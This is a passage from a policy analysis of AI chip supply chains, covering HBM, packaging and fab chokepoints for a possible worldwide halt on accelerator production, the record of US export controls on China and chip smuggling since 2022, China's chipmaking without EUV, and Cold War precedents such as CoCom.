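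### High-bandwidth memory

Outside China, three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against $7.6 billion, according to an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein reported in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). South Korea has jurisdiction over Samsung and SK Hynix, and the United States has jurisdiction over Micron. If South Korea acted alone, Micron could keep supplying a fraction of the market.

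Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into AI chips. If HBM deliveries stopped, AI chip output would fall after about two months, or later if chip designers had stocks of HBM. A new manufacturer would need years to start producing it. Even experienced makers have trouble with each new generation. SK Hynix was late with its latest, HBM4, because of problems with the memory's data signals.

SK Hynix turned some of its HBM capacity over to ordinary memory during that delay. Both are DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and a factory can use much of the same equipment for either. Stopping HBM production could therefore help other electronics rather than harm them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. They put HBM at about 9% of all DRAM demand in bits, which implies about 22% of the wafers. If makers could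 convert all of those wafers, the supply of ordinary memory would rise by nearly 30%.

Buyers of phones and computers would welcome that. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reported that soaring prices raised DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to nearly five times its level of a year earlier, while the volume sold grew only about 4%.

The memory makers might resist less than one would expect. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, puts Samsung and SK Hynix's combined third-quarter DRAM revenue at about $128 billion. Bernstein estimates that HBM made up only about an eighth of that, and ordinary DRAM now earns margins close to or above those of HBM. But AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, so its price would probably drop too if companies stopped building data centres.

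Designers could also try to do without HBM. The American company Cerebras makes an accelerator as large as a whole wafer and stores data in fast memory on the wafer. Other chips use ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card reads its graphics memory at about 1,000 GB/s, faster than the 800 GB/s of the TPU v5e, which has HBM. Current gaming cards fall well short of the TPU v5p's 2,765 GB/s. A ban on HBM would stop the best current designs, but a determined designer could build an accelerator that falls between the two fifth-generation TPUs. To stop accelerators entirely, governments would also need a rule for fabs.

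### Packaging and server assembly

AI accelerators use most of the world's advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used more than 90% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, although their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Halting this packaging would reduce accelerator output after about two months and barely affect phones or laptops.

A halt to TSMC's advanced packaging would be easier to get around than a halt to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). But TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reported that orders were already spilling over to SPIL, part of Taiwan's ASE group, and to Amkor and Intel in the United States. Amkor has packaged Nvidia's H200, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging process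 for some of their chips.

Packaging capacity can also grow fast. TSMC went from about 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. An established packaging company could probably replace a large part of TSMC's capacity in one to three years. The largest packages would take longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says he knows of no other company that mass-produces packages five times the size of a single lithography exposure.

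Server assembly is the quickest step to stop and the easiest to replace. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do this work at plants in several countries. Output would stop within days or weeks, but another electronics company could set up a line in months, and data centre owners could do some of the work themselves.

### Raw materials that look like control points

Mines in Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Popular accounts often say that the whole chip industry depends on the town. If that were true, the United States could stop the world's chip production by closing two companies' mines.

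Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine in September 2024. Production resumed within weeks, and no major fab stopped. The closure was too short to prove that the industry could manage for years without Spruce Pine, but accelerators would probably be among the last products affected, because manufacturers keep stocks of crucibles and wafers. They can also buy lower-grade quartz from elsewhere and purify it, or use synthetic material at a higher price.

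AI companies could also outbid everyone else. The world produces enough silicon each year for about 110 million standard 300-millimetre wafers. The processors in American accelerators used about 400,000 wafers in 2025, or less than 0.4% of that number. Adding the wafers for HBM would bring the share to a few percent. Keeping the mines closed would therefore be certain to stop AI chip production only after the shortage had shut down most production of solar panels and ordinary chips.

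Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon for chipmaking lasers until Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices soared, but fabs used their stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. A material makes a poor control point if buyers can store it and use so little of it that its price hardly matters to them.

### Who would have to stop making TPUs

Google designs its TPUs with the American company Broadcom, which Epoch AI describes as its long-running partner, and has also brought in MediaTek of Taiwan. TSMC makes the silicon and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron provide the memory, and companies such as Celestica of Canada assemble servers.

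The American government could stop TPU production on its own by giving orders to Google and Broadcom, but this would do little to reduce the world's supply of accelerators. Wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, so TSMC would probably sell Google's capacity to Nvidia or Amazon, as long as their designs could use it. Google could also buy Nvidia's chips.

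To stop production of the TPU and its substitutes, governments would have to act on the suppliers that all chip designers share. Outside China, whose chip industry would need separate treatment, five companies are essential. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. They are headquartered in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose governments would each have to forbid their own companies to make accelerators. Ideally, the countries that host their foreign plants would do the same.

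### Ranking the control points

The table compares the steps by how many suppliers each has, how specific each is to AI, and how long a stop would last before someone could replace the missing supplier. The times for newcomers are rough estimates that assume nobody prevents them from buying equipment.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Governments | Time for a newcomer | When accelerator output would fall | Share used for AI |
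|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | About 10 years | Not at all for existing designs | Small |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, Germany, United States | More than 10 years | From about 2028, or within months if servicing stops | About a quarter to a third of leading-edge wafers |
| Other fab equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | About 10 years | Much as for EUV | Small |
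| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 5–10 years | After about 4 months | About a quarter to a third at the leading edge |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 3–5 years for a company that already makes DRAM | After about 2 months, plus stocks | Nearly all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | Taiwan, United States | 1–3 years | After about 2 months | 80–90% |
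| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and many others | Many | Months | Within weeks | Varies by plant |

Wafer fabrication is the best place to stop production if the ban has to work within a year. TSMC alone accounts for most of the output, and governments can spare other electronics by banning only accelerator orders. However, the fab has to recognise those orders correctly, and inspectors have to be able to check that it does.

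HBM is a close second. Its customers would not need to be sorted in this way, because almost all of them make AI chips, and a ban would make ordinary memory cheaper. Its main weakness is that chip designers can avoid it by accepting slower memory. Packaging is also specific to AI, but more companies can do it and they can expand faster. Governments that controlled both fabs and HBM would have a backup if one control was evaded, and could add packaging at little extra cost to consumers.

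Restricting EUV machines would be a poor way to stop chip production quickly, but it is the best protection against rebuilding it. Nobody has come close to matching ASML's machines, and a country that left an agreement could not expand its fabs much without them. A ban on new machines would also hold back ordinary computing, and the cost to consumers would grow every year. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence for decades may accept that, but one planning a three-year pause would get more from the other controls.

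### New fabs in more countries

Chip production is spreading to new countries, mainly because governments want supplies that a war over Taiwan could not cut off. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported in October that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way. The company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. It is installing equipment in its second Arizona fab, which should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and is considering building in Texas. Samsung has built a fab in Texas, and Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona.

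Japan and Europe are further behind. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes older types of chip, and the one it is building with European partners in Dresden will too. Rapidus, which the Japanese government set up with local industry in 2022, has aimed to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Intel runs an EUV fab in Ireland but cancelled a large project in Germany in 2025. Most of the important new memory fabs will not start production until 2028, the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported.

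These projects put fabs in more countries without creating many new competitors. TSMC will own most of the advanced capacity, including the plants outside Taiwan. When Tesla and SpaceX proposed a chip factory called Terafab, Wei was willing to discuss working together, but only if TSMC ran the plant. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes TSMC as increasingly open about the bargaining power it gets from its technology and scale.

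Economies of scale explain much of that power. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and a rival would have to spend on a similar scale before it had comparable sales. Gwern cites an estimate of more than $32 billion for one TSMC fab due in 2028. Gwern also points to the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as a manufacturer makes more of a product. In chipmaking, each batch helps engineers find defects, so the company with the most customers learns fastest. Even TSMC pays more to make chips abroad and expects its foreign fabs to reduce profit margins for years.

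Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks may loosen the longer governments wait. The packaging bottleneck is already loosening, but TSMC's share of contract chipmaking has grown. The larger change is in which governments could restart production. If the United States left an agreement in 2028, it could order the Arizona fabs to make accelerators without Taiwan's permission. It would then have to keep its EUV machines running without help from the Netherlands and find enough HBM, since Micron, the American supplier, makes less than a fifth of the world's supply.

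## How export controls on AI chips have worked since 2022

No government has limited the world's output of AI chips. The closest test is the export controls that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have imposed on China since 2022, which deny chips and chipmaking machines to some buyers but do not limit total production. A chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in Shanghai can go to a customer in Texas instead, and world sales of AI computing power have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. The controls are therefore poor evidence of how much a cap would slow AI, but much better evidence of how well governments can keep chips from a determined buyer and what that buyer then builds for itself.

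### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. Nvidia could no longer sell its best accelerators to China. American toolmakers needed a licence to supply any Chinese fab that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or comparably advanced memory. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a fab in any way.

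The rules also applied to foreign companies. The United States claims authority over certain chips made anywhere in the world if the maker used American software or equipment, as every advanced fab does. TSMC therefore had to turn away some Chinese orders.

Lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States needed those governments' help to restrict them. The Dutch had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's most advanced deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which are an older type than EUV.

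The Dutch had announced their plan six months earlier, and Chinese fabs used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Many of the machines were models just below the Dutch threshold. The Netherlands did not bring those models under its own licensing until September 2024.

The American revision of October 2023 closed the gap that Nvidia's redesigned chips had used and required licences for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies were located. The Bureau added HBM in December 2024, more than two years after the first chip controls. By then, Chinese companies had bought large stocks of it. China retaliated the same month by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products from chips to military equipment. China makes 99% of the world's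 primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

### Policy reversals since 2025

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 came closer than any other rule to rationing computing power worldwide. It left 18 allies almost unrestricted and continued to bar China and other arms-embargoed countries. It capped every other country's chip imports at 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, not counting small purchases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that approved companies from the United States and some allied countries could also get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world.

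Companies never had to comply with the framework. In May 2025, days before the main requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. The department did not issue a replacement for the next eighteen months.

The US government also changed its policy on direct sales to China. It blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders. The government reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the chip, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it.

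On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. Officials would review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An American laboratory had to test samples of each shipment. The policy also rationed supply, though only between China and the United States. A seller could ship China at most half as many units of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and it had to certify that the exports would not take foundry capacity away from American buyers.

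Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 H200s, or around 1% of the computing power that chipmakers sold worldwide in a quarter.

In March 2026 reporters learned of a draft rule that would have required licences for AI chip exports to every country, and the Commerce Department withdrew it. On the last Sunday in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, as they had since November 2023. The requirement had been in doubt for a year because the Diffusion Framework was dropped. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips such companies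 received during that year. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Framework and restricted the renting of chips abroad by Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters in China. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt from this rule. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, although American companies building there do not.

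Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take less than six weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. A Chinese developer could rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

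Congress has tried to make the controls harder for an administration to relax. According to Lawfare, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first passed the Senate, but Congress did not enact it. Three other bills go further:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China.
- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment that China buys from other countries.
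- The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether an exported chip has been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose between methods such as location signals and periodic audits.

Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bills. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the House bill included all three acts and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The SAFE Chips Act, a Senate proposal to make officials refuse licences for advanced chips for 30 months, is not one of the three. None of these bills would limit global chip production.

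### How many chips got through

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a third country that claims to need them for its own data centre, then sends them to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal about 3% of the computing power sold worldwide that year. The range is wide because investigators see only the shipments that someone reports or catches. At the time, the Bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

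Criminal cases give a lower bound on chip smuggling, though not always a clear one. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In another case that month, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is over $280,000 each, about the price of a server with eight H100s, so the 600 "chips" may be servers containing about 4,800 chips.

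Chinese companies probably got more computing power through ordinary rental contracts than through smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres overseas, and 7% from smuggling. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Diffusion Framework was not being enforced.

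The largest known leak went through TSMC. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI accelerators, had been on an American blacklist since 2019, but it got TSMC to make the processors through companies that concealed its role. Gregory Allen, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), put the total at more than two million dies, or pieces of silicon. TSMC stopped supplying the suspected intermediary in late 2024, after a research company took an Ascend chip apart and found a TSMC die inside. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so two million could yield up to a million accelerators, with computing power equal to about 800,000 H100s. That is more than five times the median estimate for a year's smuggling.

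### How the shortage affected Chinese developers

China still has far less computing power than the United States. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, and China hosted 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their machines. It also counts computers by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

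Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek later attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge to training it with less computation than its rivals used. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research. Companies have a motive to exaggerate a shortage that excuses their results, but these remarks fit with how much they pay to rent or smuggle chips.

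Despite the controls, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average since 2023. One reason is that the controls took effect late. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 rules. The main training took less than two months, and a later ban on selling the H800 did not affect the ones DeepSeek already owned. The company also cut its costs with more efficient software. A chip shortage can hold back an industry by leaving fewer chips for experiments and customers, even if it doesn't stop a good team from training a good model.

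### Making advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors on deep-ultraviolet machines, most of them from ASML. A lithography machine can't print lines much narrower than a quarter of its light's wavelength divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. The limit is 36 nanometres for a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, and ASML's immersion machines print lines as narrow as 38 nanometres. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print lines 13 nanometres wide.

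Lines 38 nanometres wide with equal gaps between them repeat every 76 nanometres. A 7-nanometre process needs some wires to repeat about every 40 nanometres, and parts of the transistors about every 30. To reach these spacings, SMIC's engineers print a line, coat both its sides with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two lines. Doing this twice turns each printed line into four, which repeat every 19 nanometres. Each round adds deposition and etching steps, and small errors accumulate.

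The method works, but many of the chips it produces are defective. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips from SMIC worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Each processor die is roughly 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. If 40% of them work, a wafer yields about 32 good dies, enough for about 16 Ascend 910Cs at two per chip. SMIC has also made a denser process for Huawei's phone chips without EUV, but that process is still behind TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020.

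The table compares Huawei's chips with others covered earlier. Huawei announced the figures for the 950DT and the 960 in September 2025.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 7,344 | 95 | 2,765 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,800 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | due late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
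| Huawei Ascend 960 | due 2027 | 16,000 | 288 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia R200 | 2026 | 140,000 or more | 288 | 22,000 |

The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, although it can use shorter number formats that the older chip lacks. The 960 would match the arithmetic speed that Nvidia reached in 2022 and have much better memory. Huawei has since split the 960 into two versions, due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The first is three quarters ahead of the original schedule, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

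Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, but it draws nearly four times as much power. This may be a manageable weakness because China has been adding electricity supply quickly. Software is another weakness. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a successful run and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

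### Memory and the attempt to build EUV machines

China may find HBM harder to make in quantity than processors. Manufacturers thin the memory chips, drill thousands of tiny holes through each one, fill the holes with metal and stack eight or more chips. A single bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each layer succeeded 97% of the time, only 78% of eight-layer stacks would work.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was sending customers samples of HBM3 memory in 2025, about three years after SK Hynix began mass-producing it. SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. Huawei had relied mainly on Korean memory bought before the December 2024 controls, and SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out around the end of 2025. Huawei has announced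 in-house memory for its newer chips, which may ease the shortage if the company can make enough.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. An EUV machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that gives off 13.5-nanometre light. Glass lenses absorb that light, so extremely smooth mirrors must focus it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that filled nearly an entire factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to machines that customers used for high-volume production, but unlike the Shenzhen team, it had to find out whether the method would work.

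China is closer to having its own immersion lithography machine. In 2025 SMIC was testing one designed for 28-nanometre chips, and engineers could use it to make finer chips through multiple patterning, as they do with ASML's machines. It would let SMIC expand without foreign suppliers, though it would not give China better chips than it has now.

### China's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported that for 2026 the company aimed to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. If Huawei used all of those dies in pairs, it would have 800,000 accelerators. These would be equivalent to around 650,000 H100s, or about 2% of the 33 million H100-equivalents estimated to be sold worldwide in 2026. Cambricon, the best-known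 of Huawei's Chinese competitors, planned to make 500,000 weaker chips, which would still leave the two companies' combined output below a million H100-equivalents.

These plans may have been too optimistic. The dies would need only about 50,000 wafers a year, but also 6.4 million HBM stacks, more than three times as many as SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make. According to Peddie, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

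Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's total computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei would make more and better chips each year, but Nvidia's output would grow faster. McGuire wants to keep the controls, and his forecast predates Huawei's faster schedule. Even if Huawei's 2027 output were three times his forecast, it would be about 6% of Nvidia's.

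### Bought time or a stronger rival

Supporters of the export controls think the controls have delayed China's progress in AI. Chinese companies would have more computing power if they could buy freely from Nvidia, and China's factories have so far replaced only a small part of the supply those companies lost.

Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reply that the controls gave Chinese suppliers a protected market. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to put up with Huawei's software, and SMIC had little reason to buy Chinese tools when American ones were better. The revenue of Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, doubled between 2022 and 2024. These critics believe the United States gained a temporary advantage in chips but created a permanent competitor with its own supply chain.

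China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, though critics are right that the controls gave it more incentive to build one. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. When the United States allowed sales again, Beijing discouraged purchases. Selling China more chips might therefore have done little to slow its own industry.

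One way to distinguish these readings is to see whether Huawei's sales suffer when Nvidia can legally sell to China. They apparently did not in 2026, when Huawei could not meet demand even while Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of chips there. That suggests factory capacity, rather than a lack of customers, limited Huawei's sales. However, Beijing was also pressuring buyers, which makes this a poor test.

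China's share of world output would be more informative. If its production grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double annually, from about 2% in 2026 to 16% in 2029. McGuire's forecast suggests that the share will fall instead. The best test of the critics' case would be whether China builds a production line that makes 7-nanometre chips at a good yield using only Chinese machines. If it did so well before 2030, and its engineers had turned to Chinese machines only because they could not import others, the controls would have done considerable harm to those who imposed them.

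For now, the evidence on chips favours the supporters, while the question about machines is still open. Both sides could be right, since controls might leave China short of chips until about 2030 but less dependent on foreign suppliers after that. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should care much more about the shortage, and people who expect it later should care more about China's reduced dependence.

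### What carries over to a worldwide limit

Smuggling should be harder under a worldwide limit. Most chips smuggled into China came from a large and growing legal supply in other countries, where a few thousand missing servers were easy to overlook. If production stopped, smugglers would have to take chips from existing data centres, whose owners could not replace them. But chip prices would be much higher, which would make diverting a shipment more profitable.

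Renting chips would also be less of a problem under a production cap, which limits the total supply regardless of who uses it. Renting undermined the export controls because they were meant to restrict who used the chips.

Advance notice of a production stop would do as much harm as it did before the Dutch rules. Companies could stockpile wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and then finish the accelerators in secret, so a stop would have to cover unfinished parts from the first day.

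The TSMC case shows the risk of relying on fabs to refuse AI orders. TSMC had expert staff and strong legal reasons to avoid Huawei, yet it made about two million dies for the company. It knew what it was making but was wrong about who had ordered it. A ban on all accelerators would avoid this problem because the fab would only have to recognise the design, whereas a cap with permits for certain customers would still require it to identify the customer. The November rule gives fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in a restricted country is not an AI chip.

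Inconsistent policy did at least as much damage as evasion. The United States blocked, allowed, extended and then tightened sales to China within twenty months, and it left its rule for the rest of the world unenforced for longer than the rule had existed before that. It also used the controls in trade talks. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, around the time China suspended its ban on mineral exports. China extended its suspension in November 2026, although it objected to the new chip rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents had met days earlier without settling their dispute over AI chips.

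A worldwide limit would also have to include China's separate supply chain. If China took part, production would mainly have to stop at SMIC, the fabs that work with Huawei, and CXMT, which are all under one government. If China stayed out, its current output would matter little at first, because at one million H100-equivalents a year it would need a year and a half to equip one data centre as large as the biggest of November 2026.

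Growth could change that. Suppose everyone else stopped production at the start of 2027, while China made one million H100-equivalents that year and doubled its output annually. By the end of 2031 it would have made 31 million, as many as would still be working from the world's present stock. At today's yield and chip performance, its 2031 output would require about 100,000 wafers a month, several times most estimates of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity in 2025. Better yields and designs would reduce that number, but China would probably still need many more lithography machines. Export controls on equipment would therefore remain useful if China stayed outside the agreement, at least until it could make enough good machines of its own.

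## What earlier limits on technology achieved

Governments have tried versions of most of these limits on other technologies. During the Cold War, Western countries kept advanced goods from the Soviet bloc, much as the United States now keeps chips from China. In 1922 the main naval powers limited both the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each fleet, which is roughly a generation limit combined with a production cap. In 1987 Japan's government made memory-chip companies cut output. Inspectors have tracked nuclear material for decades. Nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer.

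### CoCom and Soviet computing

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and, from 1953, Japan. They drew up lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries unless all the others consented. The industrial list covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, jet engines and computers.

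CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) put its permanent staff at about a dozen and its annual budget at roughly $500,000. Each member had a veto but seldom used it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), members refused only 12 of 1,380 requests for exceptions in 1974. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up more than half of that value in most of the later years. The United States wanted the strictest lists but also made about half the requests, because its companies sold the computers that Soviet buyers most wanted.

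Soviet engineers finished the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe in 1951, but by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). Goodman blames mainly Soviet decisions. The armed forces did not press for better computers, officials stopped specialists from travelling, and planners rewarded factories for the number of machines they made, whether or not customers could use them. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of their most important computer and its successor in about 15 years, while IBM built over 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963. Soviet engineers later copied IBM's designs and got respectable hardware, but a repair that took hours or days in the United States could still take a year.

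Officials at the time disagreed about how far Soviet technology lagged and why. The Pentagon calculated that stolen technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a factor, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. For information technology as a whole, the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cited Western experts who estimated the lag at five to ten years or more.

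CoCom's export controls probably added a few years to a technology gap that the Soviet economy would have produced anyway. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, and he had reason to give a high figure. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* goes further than this evidence supports when it says that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that controls on China will achieve less, because Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at putting foreign technology to use.

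Soviet experience supports limiting factories rather than knowledge. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology, and they obtained many designs and samples. Soviet industry still could not make competitive chips from them.

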